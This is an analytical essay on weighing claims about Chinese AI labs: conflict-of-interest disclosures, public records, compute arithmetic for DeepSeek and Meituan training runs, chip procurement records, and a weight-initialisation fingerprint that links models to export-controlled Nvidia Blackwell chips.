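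The choosers who received the disclosure trusted the advice less and liked their choice less. They followed the advice anyway because refusing would have looked unhelpful or implied that the adviser was corrupt. They followed it less often when the disclosure came privately from someone else, when they could choose in private, or when they had time to think.

Disclosing a conflict probably puts little pressure on readers of published analysis, since they can ignore the advice without offending anybody. The pressure is greater in a briefing. If a consultant tells an official that a chip company is a client, the official may find it awkward to reject the advice there and then. The official could ask for the disclosure in writing beforehand, ideally from the organiser, and wait until the next day to decide.

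### When disclosure restrains the adviser

Later studies were more encouraging. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when recipients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when recipients could punish bad advice. Sah found that disclosure made advisers more careful where a professional norm required them to put the client first.

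Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so any answer outside it was plainly a lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a recipient only had to ask for a penalty and the system automatically punished every liar. Advisers in the coin-jar experiment had a $20 range and could plausibly claim an honest mistake. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the article ends with the standard statement declaring no conflicts of interest. Such statements usually cover financial interests but not a scholar's stake in having been right. The objection is still sound because it concerns features of the experiments that anyone can look up.

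Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) reviews studies of laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. In Massachusetts, prescriptions of several kinds of drug, including generics, fell after such a law. A federal law hardly changed average payments, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that posted payments online, payments fell for doctors who had received less than $100 and rose for those who had received more. Publicity may therefore discourage casual ties more than serious ones. Deck and Tracy's own coin-jar experiment suggested that disclosure rules may be unnecessary where advisers must compete for clients.

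Whether disclosure helps seems to depend on whether anyone can catch a biased adviser. If a newsletter writer with shares in a lab inflates its new model's test scores, other people can run the model within days, so disclosure should make the writer careful. If the same writer says that the lab's culture is unusually responsible, or that a regulator is about to relax a rule, a wrong claim looks like an honest misjudgment even years later. These claims resemble the coin-jar estimates, and disclosure protects readers less.

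Published analysis differs from the laboratory in other ways. The students were anonymous and dealt with each other for an hour or so, whereas a writer's old articles stay online for critics to find. The advisers' pay depended directly on one person's guess, but a think tank's grant rarely depends on one paragraph. These differences should make writers more careful than the advisers were. But the advisers passed on a single number, while a writer can slant an article by choosing what to include, which is harder to notice and correct for.

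A second opinion can help readers discount conflicted advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which people took one piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from an unconflicted adviser, but only if they knew which adviser had the conflict, the bias was obvious and they received both opinions together. Since unconflicted experts on foreign labs are rare, readers may have to compare sources with opposite interests, such as a chip seller and a supporter of export controls. The study didn't test that kind of comparison, but it is more practical than guessing how far to discount a single source.

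### What four intermediaries disclose

In the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI described itself as independent and "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups". That rules out the funding foreign readers would worry about most, but it doesn't identify who funds the organisation.

A statement about funding also doesn't cover Concordia's other ties. It hosted its own forum at the 2025 World AI Conference, where China's premier gave the opening remarks, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It therefore has the same reason for tact as other organisers of meetings. Its founder, Brian Tse, had a post at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a Western research group, and had once worked at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). Those jobs could make an official in Beijing as suspicious as the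 conference could make a reader in Washington, but neither would have evidence that anyone directs what Concordia writes.

The Brussels think tank CFG is more specific about money. In *Our funding*, it says its seed funding came from two foundations and names the Dreamery Foundation. It refuses money from political parties and "primary funding" from governments or corporations. The word "primary" would allow smaller grants from governments or corporations, and CFG says it is seeking money from public institutions.

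The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, goes further by ruling out commercial funding. In *Funding Partnerships*, it says it relies on charitable donations but also has partnerships with AI labs and governments. A partner that gives no money can still be hard to criticise if the next project depends on its cooperation.

Nathan Labenz's podcast names its sponsors on the same page as an interview with Tse, *Chinese AI*. This placement is useful because listeners see the sponsors alongside the content they might affect, but a sponsor list doesn't usually show how much each company pays. Similarly, knowing the largest customers of SemiAnalysis, a paid research firm, would help readers judge its estimate of DeepSeek's chips more than a general assurance of independence would.

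Statements like these are mostly about money, which is easy to list, and leave out the fear of losing access.

### A model disclosure

The following example is for an invented newsletter writer in Shanghai who has visited an American lab:

> I spent three days at the lab in March. It paid for my hotel, about $700, and I paid for my flights. About 70 percent of my income comes from subscribers. Another 20 percent comes from an investment fund that owns shares in Chinese chip makers, and the rest from speaking fees. I have received no money from any government in the past three years, and I own no shares in AI or chip companies. The lab checked its employees' quotations and asked me to remove one, which I did. It did not see the rest of the article. It refused to discuss its chip suppliers, and a press officer sat in on every interview. If this article annoys the lab, I will probably lose my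 invitation to its developer conference in October, where I find many of my stories.

This disclosure takes less than a minute to read, and each sentence helps the reader judge a different part of the article. The fund's holdings are a reason to look for a second source on how American and Chinese chips compare. The press officer's presence makes the staff's silence about internal disputes less informative. The October invitation is a reason to give criticism of the lab more weight than praise.

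Disclosing the amount is useful because readers should react differently to a $700 hotel bill than to a $70,000 consulting contract. Writers should also avoid phrases such as "may have interests in companies mentioned", which are too vague to help. Given the experiments, even a precise disclosure probably won't lead readers to discount claims by the right amount, but it does tell them which ones to check elsewhere.

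### When openness could hurt someone

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make readers trust an honest writer less. In a role-playing study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who heard a doctor disclose a financial interest trusted the doctor less, even though the advice was identical. If readers react this way to every disclosure, writers will learn not to disclose.

Suppose that of 100 people who write about a lab, 40 have received its money, and half of those 40 disclose it. Of the 80 who disclose nothing, 20 have also received money, so a reader who trusts only those 80 will be trusting a funded writer a quarter of the time. Readers should react most harshly to hidden interests, since a concealed payment is much stronger evidence than a disclosed one that someone is secretly directing the writer.

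Disclosure can harm other people more than the writer. A Chinese researcher who helped to arrange a visit might be questioned by the police if an article named them, and an American scientist who lists a Chinese grant might fear being charged, as Gang Chen was before prosecutors dropped the case. Naming a foundation can also endanger the small groups it supports in other countries. Some disclosure rules allow for these risks. US House committees can redact witnesses' disclosures for privacy or security, and British officials can keep an entry off the public register if publishing it would put someone at risk.

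Writers can usually protect other people while disclosing their own interests. The model disclosure names no employee, and the writer could leave out the month of the visit if it would identify someone. If a funder must stay anonymous, the writer can say what kind of organisation it is and roughly what share of income it provides, and give the name in confidence to an editor who can confirm the description. The writer should also tell readers that something is missing, because they have no reason to ask if the disclosure looks complete.

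## What can public records and published models show about a foreign lab?

When a disclosure gives readers a reason to doubt a claim, they can often check it best against open data, meaning material anyone can inspect, such as published model weights, technical papers, company filings, tenders and legal texts. But labs write much of this material themselves. When DeepSeek reports in a paper how long it trained a model, readers have only its word, as they would if one of its engineers had told them in conversation. The paper is still more useful because its claim is exact, dated and public, so anyone can compare it with other evidence.

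### Which record suits which claim

| Record | What it can show | Who produces it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical paper | A model's design and reported training time | The lab | The lab can leave out failed runs and chip names |
| Model weights | A model's size and what it can do | The lab | The lab may offer customers a different version |
| Independent test | Performance on particular tasks | Outside testers | The lab may have trained on the questions |
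| Share prospectus | Revenue, losses and legal risks | The company, its banks and auditors | Flattering definitions, unnamed customers |
| Tender or award | What a public body wanted, from whom and at what price | The buyer | False labels, or a supplier who never delivers |
| Job advertisement | Skills and tools a lab wants | The lab | The lab may never hire anyone |
| Patent | An invention the company wanted to protect | The company and a patent office | The company may never use it |
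| Satellite image | Buildings, cooling and power equipment | A satellite operator | An empty hall looks like a full one |
| Chip teardown | Who made the parts | An engineering firm | The sample may not be typical |

Published weights are the best evidence of what a model can do, and some researchers also look in them for traces of the training hardware. But test results also depend on who runs the model, so one bad score may be due to the host. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which GLM-4.6, from the Beijing lab Zhipu, scored from about 0 to 85 percent on the same science questions, depending on which company hosted it.

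Ríos and colleagues also measured how much developers reveal about hardware. They searched the model pages, papers and code of nearly 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 models and no sign of any chip for more than 40 percent. They searched for terms such as "CUDA", Nvidia's programming platform. Finding such a term is good evidence that a model's code runs on Nvidia chips but weaker evidence that the lab trained the model on them. American companies were no more open. Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose which chips they used for which model.

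Prospectuses are the best public evidence of a lab's finances, because auditors check the accounts and people responsible for a false prospectus can face prosecution. Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax both published one before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax reported revenue of about $53 million and a loss of $512 million for the first nine months of 2025. Much of that loss came from a change in the accounting value of its preferred shares, and without such items the loss was about $186 million. MiniMax disclosed this, but someone who quoted the $512 million as its spending on AI would still be badly wrong. Auditors don't test models, so a prospectus's claims about technical leadership deserve no more weight than advertising.

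Job advertisements and patents are better evidence of plans than of results. If a lab advertises for engineers who know Huawei's software, it probably intends to use Huawei's chips, but the work may fail. Patent applications usually become public about 18 months after filing, which is a long time in AI.

Satellite images can test claims about large clusters. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips would draw about 23 megawatts. A site that draws that much power needs cooling equipment and power lines that are visible from above, but an image can't show whose chips are inside or what they are computing.

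Taking a chip apart can show where it was made. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights opened Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a processor made by TSMC in Taiwan, so a chip described as "domestic" may have been designed in China but made elsewhere. Engineers can also record what a chip does while it runs a model. According to China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design*, SemiAnalysis did this with an early sample of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. A manufacturer can pick a good chip to send out early, so later tests on chips bought in the ordinary way would be stronger evidence.

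### Two chips for a management school

In November 2026 CNN found that at least six Chinese universities on an American trade blacklist had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Two of them, both known for their military ties, had reported purchases in the previous few months.

Reuters had described one case in detail eight days earlier. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft and missiles, and has been on the blacklist, called the Entity List, since 2001. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) cites a notice on the university's website dated 21 October. The notice listed a local company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, as the supplier of two Nvidia H200 chips to the management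 school for 874,700 yuan ($123,000).

The university published this notice as part of a routine purchase, so it had little reason to lie about the chips. But as EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) points out, the notice doesn't establish whether the supplier delivered them, where they came from or whether anyone exported them in breach of American rules. Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner, which makes delivery more likely, but Reuters couldn't find contact details for the supplier.

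A tender shows that a buyer wants something, and an award shows that it has chosen a supplier. Headlines often treat both as purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* retells a New York Times review of 3,800 procurement records, in which about 500 showed military units seeking Nvidia hardware. "Acquiring" is stronger than the records support. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* more carefully reported that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids to supply blacklisted institutions, but that the records did not show Nvidia products in every deal.

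C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), marks which examples are awarded contracts and which is still a tender. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. Buyers can also disguise what they want. According to Live in the Future, a little-known website, one university in Henan asked for the export-compliant H20 but specified performance far beyond what an H20 can deliver. If the publicity leads buyers to stop naming chips, the count could fall while purchases rise.

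Reuters, CNN and C4ADS all relied on procurement records. Their agreement is strong evidence that public institutions keep announcing chip purchases, but it adds little evidence that the chips arrived. The records also can't show how many chips DeepSeek has, because private companies don't have to publish their purchases this way.

### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in December 2024, contains the best-known figure in Chinese AI. The company reported 2.788 million hours of use on Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

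> 2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

A reader can test the hours. Engineers estimate the computation in a training run as six operations for each active parameter and each token. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

> 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek attributed 2.664 million of the hours to pre-training, which works out at about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is roughly a third of an H800's maximum speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its maximum with the 8-bit numbers that V3 mostly used. Both fractions are believable, but a speed above the maximum would have shown that something was wrong.

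The $2 price per chip-hour was an assumption, since DeepSeek used its own chips. Procurement records offer a rough comparison. In 2026 a supplier offered the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences H800s at 10 yuan (about $1.40) per chip-hour, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026). At that price, V3's run would have cost $3.9 million. Chips get cheaper to rent as they age, so $2 looks reasonable for 2024. Even at $4, the run would have cost about $11 million.

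DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million was probably about right for V3's final training run, but many readers mistook it for the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Cunningham estimates that the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model. If that held for V3, the computing alone would have cost at least $28 million, before salaries and data.

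### Fifty thousand chips for a month

In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese chips. If true, this is important because most earlier claims about Chinese chips concerned running a model or adjusting a finished one.

It isn't even entirely clear what Meituan claimed. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of the company's own post, says the model was trained on more than 50,000 domestic chips for more than a month, but Tabbit warns that it couldn't recheck the original. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says Meituan never stated the number of chips. An early copy of the model's page on Hugging Face, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, mentions only "millions of accelerator-hours". Cunningham also attributes the 50,000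 figure to Meituan, so it probably appeared in the blog post but not on the model page.

The arithmetic starts the same way as for V3. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion parameters per token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens:

> 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations

The time this takes depends on the chip, which Meituan didn't name. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM* reports that Meituan called memory the main bottleneck because each chip had much less of it than an H800. An H800 has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham infers that the chips were similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has 64, and rules out the newer 910C, which has 128. Others have guessed the 910C. Both could be right, because a 910C contains two processors with 64 gigabytes each, and Meituan may have counted processors. In that case,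 50,000 "chips" would be 25,000 of the product Huawei sells.

A 910B-class processor can perform at most about 375 trillion operations per second. Cunningham assumes that it achieves 30 percent of its maximum while training, a figure Huawei has reported for a smaller cluster, and that the cluster makes progress between 40 and 75 percent of the time, with failures and restarts taking up the rest. At 60 percent:

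> 375 trillion × 0.3 × 0.6 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip per day
>
> 1.01 × 10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 5.8 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 35 days

Cunningham's own estimate is 33 days. The full range of assumptions gives 28 to 52, so "more than a month" fits.

Meituan's figure of "millions" of hours fits less well. Fifty thousand chips running for 35 days make 42 million chip-hours, which most people would call tens of millions. Even if the chips ran continuously at maximum speed, the work would take about 7.5 million chip-hours. Meituan was probably writing loosely, but a reader who took "millions" to mean two or three million would have to conclude that the run was impossible.

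### Why a plausible claim is not a confirmed one

The calculation shows that Meituan could have trained the model as it said, but it is equally consistent with other accounts. Thirty thousand of the same chips could have done the work in 58 days, which is also more than a month. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, 10,000 Nvidia H800s could have done it in 34 days, so the calculation can't show whether Meituan used Chinese or American chips.

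A company that wanted to invent a training run could also do these calculations first. Suppose a true claim would pass the check 95 percent of the time and a false one 80 percent of the time. If a reader starts out 60 percent confident in a claim, a pass (likelihood ratio of about 1.2) raises that to 64 percent, and a failure (likelihood ratio of 0.25) lowers it to 27 percent. So the check is worth doing mainly because a claim might fail it.

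Corroboration, meaning support from evidence that doesn't depend on the original source, would be much more convincing. Delivery records from the chip supplier or an outside engineer's inspection of the training logs would count. Tabbit argues that Meituan's blog post and model page corroborate each other, but the same team published both on the same day, so their agreement shows only that the team was consistent.

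Popularity doesn't help much either. Before LongCat-2.0 was released, developers used it on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, under the name Owl Alpha. XYZ Labs considers this better evidence than a benchmark, because the developers didn't know who had made the model and were paying to use it. Tabbit, however, describes Owl Alpha as free, and people will use a free model that they wouldn't pay for. In any case, usage is evidence of a model's quality, not of which chips Meituan used.

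The claim is still more likely true than not. Meituan doesn't sell chips, it described its memory problems in detail, and many employees would know if it had lied. But Beijing's preference for domestic hardware gives Meituan a reason to exaggerate. Meituan was also more open about an earlier model. In *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the Meituan LongCat Team gave the length of the run and the share of time the cluster was available. For LongCat-2.0, Cunningham found no figures for the exact duration, the efficiency achieved or the time lost to failures. An outsider would need these to judge how well the Chinese chips performed.

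### The leaked transcript

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours answering investors' questions, and a transcript later spread online. The evidence that it is authentic is indirect. Cunningham cites a 25 July Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was reportedly frustrated that confidential discussions had become public. He is unlikely to have reacted that way if the transcript were entirely invented.

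His reaction doesn't show that every sentence in the transcript is accurate, though. Liang's puzzling remark about models of ten billion parameters suggests that someone may have misheard or miscopied at least one number. The two people who told The Information about Liang's forecast of Huawei deliveries support that part of the transcript, but only if they heard him themselves and hadn't just read the leak.

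According to the transcript, Liang said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham tested this four-to-one ratio by comparing Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300. The last column applies each ratio to DeepSeek's allocation.

| What the comparison measures | Huawei chips per Nvidia chip | Nvidia equivalent of 16,000 Huawei chips |
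|---|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | about 2 | 8,000 |
| Raw computation | about 5 | 3,200 |
| Running models | 2.9 to 3.3 | 4,800 to 5,500 |
| Training large models | 8 to 10 | 1,600 to 2,000 |

Liang's four-to-one ratio is therefore a fair or slightly cautious estimate for running models, where chips spend much of their time moving data through memory. It is much too generous for training, which needs more raw computation and requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Applying the ratio to training would overstate DeepSeek's Huawei capacity by at least a factor of two.

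These figures come from Cunningham's own model, whose technical details are left to a companion article. Measurements on real chips are better evidence. In June, *DeepSeekv4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) analysed how DeepSeek's V4 ran on the 950DT, and in October SemiAnalysis published tests of a related chip, the 950PR. Even if these results confirm the ratio, they won't authenticate the transcript, because anyone who follows the chip industry could have made up "four to one".

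The allocation also doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips could serve DeepSeek's current customers and handle much of its post-training, which resembles serving customers because the model spends most of the time generating answers to be scored. Reuters reported that Ascend chips did some of V4's training, but pre-training is more demanding, and there is no public evidence that Ascend chips did it.

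Another claim about V4 is easy to confuse with this one. In June the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had handled post-training of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, adjusting all of its parameters. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) attributes the work to a team led by Huawei, which has its headquarters in Shenzhen. The claim is plausible, because such training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 26 terabytes in total, and 1,000 of these chips have 128 terabytes. But DeepSeek had already published V4's weights, so another team could do this without DeepSeek's help. Its success would be evidence of what Huawei's chips can do, not of how DeepSeek made V4.

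### Monitoring instead of checking

All these checks begin after someone has made a claim. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed a system to notice developments earlier. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built a database of Chinese AI organisations, scientists and the links between them, then drew up a list of search terms in Chinese and English, which they expected to keep at between 100 and 200. Software regularly searches for these terms in the database, news, websites and a large collection of academic papers. It removes duplicates and sends alerts to analysts, who decide what matters.

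An early search found that Xiamen University had a new AI institute and had co-written 93 papers with Tencent. An earlier survey had dropped the university from its list of programmes working on general AI. The finding was useful, although Hannas and colleagues admitted that they hadn't found a major programme there. Counting papers that use a fashionable term also measures what researchers call their work, which may change when funders' preferences do.

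They also admitted that in 2021 they missed the opening of a large AI computing centre in Wuhan and plans for a general AI platform there. They had seen a clue in 2020, when they were tallying Chinese grants for brain-related AI research and found one of $10.2 million to a Wuhan professor. It was almost 90 times the average, and they left it out of the totals as an outlier.

Hannas and colleagues wanted the American government to pay for such monitoring, and argued that China had run a far larger system, aimed mainly at the United States, since 1958. An analyst who follows a few labs can do something similar by searching tenders, job advertisements and model pages every month for a short list of chip names, suppliers and researchers. The Wuhan grant is a good reason to keep a separate list of results that don't fit and to reread it before deleting anything.

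## How was the claim that Chinese labs used export-controlled Nvidia chips tested?

For almost a year, the claim that DeepSeek was using banned Nvidia chips depended on anonymous sources. In November 2026, a small research group tested it using only DeepSeek's published weights, which anyone can download. Readers can now compare the early testimony with the results.

The chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper. Shipping them to China requires a US licence, and there is no report that the US government has granted one.

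### Six people and a smuggling route

In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) described the sources only as unnamed, while The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* said there were six. The sources said the chips had gone legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them, and that dealers then took the servers apart, got them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. The servers reportedly held eight chips each, which made them easier to move.

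Few people could have known the whole story. A dealer would know about the customs papers but might never learn which lab the servers were for. An engineer at DeepSeek would know which chips the model ran on, but perhaps not how they had reached China. So although the story had six sources, each half of it may have come from fewer.

*China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), an AFP article in China Money Network, recalled Nvidia's reply that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched". This reply deserved very little weight, since a company lobbying against export controls would have said much the same whether the story was true or false. Nvidia also may not have been in a position to know, since it would have seen nothing unusual if the dealers waited until the inspections were over. The general idea was plausible, because a month earlier federal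 prosecutors had charged four people with shipping restricted chips to China through Malaysia, using a sham property company as a front.

Secondary accounts conflict on whether DeepSeek denied the story, but the original reports are consistent. DeepSeek did not respond to The Information in December or to Reuters in February. Nvidia issued the December denial, and some retellings may have attributed it to DeepSeek. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have ever publicly denied using Blackwell chips. The Chinese embassy in Washington answered Reuters, but only to object to export controls and the politicisation of trade.

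### What the official added

The senior American official who spoke to Reuters in February wouldn't say how the government knew about the chips, but added that they were "likely" in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. This suggests that the government had more to go on than The Information's article. It might have had intercepted messages or satellite images, or talked to the same dealers.

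The official's motive was just as unclear. The administration had agreed in December to let Nvidia sell China its less powerful H200 chips, but shipments had stalled over the conditions. News of smuggling could help an official who wanted to stop those sales. One former White House official told Reuters that China's reliance on smuggled chips showed what a lifeline the H200s would be. But the story also embarrassed the government by implying that its most important chip ban had failed.

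The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove the technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. This made the allegation harder to disprove, because if outsiders had examined the new model and found no sign of Blackwell chips, the official could have said that DeepSeek had removed the evidence.

DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April without naming the chips it had used for training. ChinaTalk concluded that they were Nvidia's, but also wrote that DeepSeek had been "stuck using old Hoppers", which contradicted the allegation. It translated a blogger's view that V4's compact 4-bit number format was a sign that DeepSeek was preparing for Chinese chips. But ChinaTalk noted that Blackwell chips support 4-bit numbers and Hopper chips don't, so the format fitted the smuggling story at least as well.

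In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation and alleged, under his own name, that it had also used banned chips. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is a type of Blackwell chip. Kratsios published no evidence, and neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

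### How a chip leaves a trace in a model

Unemployment Labs, a non-profit led by Will DePue, who used to work at OpenAI, tested the claim. Its report of 12 November, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026), relies on something that happens before training starts.

A new model needs a starting value for each of its billions of weights. Software produces these values with a pseudorandom number generator, whose output looks random but depends entirely on one initial number, the seed. To save time, the chip divides the job among many threads that run in parallel. Each thread produces its own fixed list of numbers, and the threads take turns filling the row of weights.

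The number of threads therefore determines where each number ends up. In the simplified example below, A1 is the first number on thread A's list, A2 is the second, and so on.

| Position in the row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with 4 threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |
| Chip with 5 threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | E1 | A2 | B2 | C2 |

Both chips use the same seed and lists, but the rows differ from the fifth position on. Anyone who knows the seed can tell from the finished row how many threads the chip had.

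On real chips, the number of threads depends on the number of cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that a large enough job uses 2,048 threads per core:

| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (standard server version), H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
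| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

Chips with the same number of cores leave the same pattern, so the method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100. It therefore can't settle the older argument over how many H100s DeepSeek had.

Training then changes most of the weights, but weights for words or symbols that never came up in training keep their starting values almost exactly, and the others keep a faint statistical relationship to theirs. *SeedPrints* (2025), a paper about tracing which models descend from which, had already found that biases from a model's starting values remain measurable throughout training. It didn't try to identify chips, but it supports this step of the argument, and it appeared before anyone had accused DeepSeek of smuggling Blackwells.

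DePue's team could recover the pattern without knowing the seed. They tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout, calculated the starting values each would have produced, and compared those values with the published weights. They then tested the best combination, unchanged, on weights they had kept out of the search. A search this large will always find something that fits by accident, but an accidental fit shouldn't carry over to new weights.

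Two of the results were then checked on real hardware. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) reports that a Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 whole rows of DeepSeek's V4-Flash bit for bit, while a Hopper H100 did not. A rented GB200 reproduced the pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### What the search found

Unemployment Labs found Blackwell patterns in six models from four labs. Each lab's earlier models matched Hopper.

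| Lab | Latest main model that matches Hopper | Models that match B200 or B300 | Models that match GB200 or GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | | Kimi K3 (July 2026), K3.1-Pro (November 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

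The six models may be only five, because K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and could be the same model with more post-training. Another Moonshot model, K2.7-Code, came out six weeks before K3. Most of it traces to Hopper chips, but one small part matches the B200 or B300, as one might expect from a lab that was switching to newer chips.

The team measured the strength of each match in sigmas, which show how far a result stands above random variation. If the real weights and the calculated starting values have a correlation of *r* across *n* weights, the usual approximation is:

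> strength in sigmas ≈ *r* × √*n*

A correlation too small to see on a graph can be overwhelming evidence when it is measured across enough weights. Across 25 million weights, a correlation of 0.01 is 50 sigma (0.01 times 5,000, the square root of 25 million). The best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The team expected the best chance match among 6 trillion tries to reach about 8 sigma, which is slightly cautious, since a normal distribution would give a little above 7.

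Chance is therefore no longer a serious explanation. But the match could still come from a systematic mistake, such as another kind of chip leaving the same pattern, and a match of 1,385 sigma doesn't make that any less likely than one of 49 does.

Cases with known answers are a better check. For 24 models whose developers had said publicly which hardware they used, the method gave the right answer every time. But a method that was wrong 12 percent of the time would still get all 24 right about once in twenty tries, so the true error rate could be that high. The answers were also public before the test, so it wasn't blind. The method's accuracy on models trained on Blackwell chips matters most here, and the main findings name only one with a known answer, Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra. Its technical report says that Nvidia used GB200s for one phase of training, and the method correctly found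 152 cores.

The results are also more credible because the method didn't find Blackwell everywhere. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 showed no Nvidia pattern, which gives some support to the company's claim that it trained the model on Chinese chips. That support is limited because Meituan may have generated the starting values in a way the search didn't cover.

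### The AMD objection

The only other explanation Unemployment Labs could find is the MI300X, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. The team confirmed that this chip leaves the same pattern when an engineer sets it to use 148 or 152 of its cores.

Nvidia and AMD chips differ very slightly in how they do one of the calculations. According to Owen, V4-Flash's published weights preserve 377 values for which the two would give different results. Of these, 363 match Nvidia's result and none match AMD's, which rules out AMD for V4-Flash. The other 14 match neither, presumably because training had changed them slightly.

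The test was inconclusive for the other five models. It is still very unlikely that the labs used AMD chips for these, since a lab would have had to configure a whole cluster in a strange way for no obvious benefit. The United States also restricts exports of AMD's MI300X to China, so labs that used it would still have been using controlled American chips.

### Whether anybody has repeated the test

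DePue published scripts and selected rows of weights for five models, including the older DeepSeek-V3. Jones had not repeated the tests by 14 November, and pointed out that releasing code is not independent confirmation. The software version and settings also have to match, because the same seed can give different numbers in a different version. A sceptic with some technical skill can still do much of the check in an afternoon by downloading V4-Flash from DeepSeek, renting a B300 and an H100, and comparing the rows.

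Some readers in Beijing will discount DePue's report because he worked at OpenAI. They could discount his conclusions about policy for that reason, but his background matters less here than it would for an ordinary source, because a script gives the same result whoever wrote it.

None of the four labs seems to have published a rebuttal. Silence is slightly more informative here than it was over distillation, because a lab that had used only Hopper chips could have discredited the analysis quite easily by releasing its original seed and settings.

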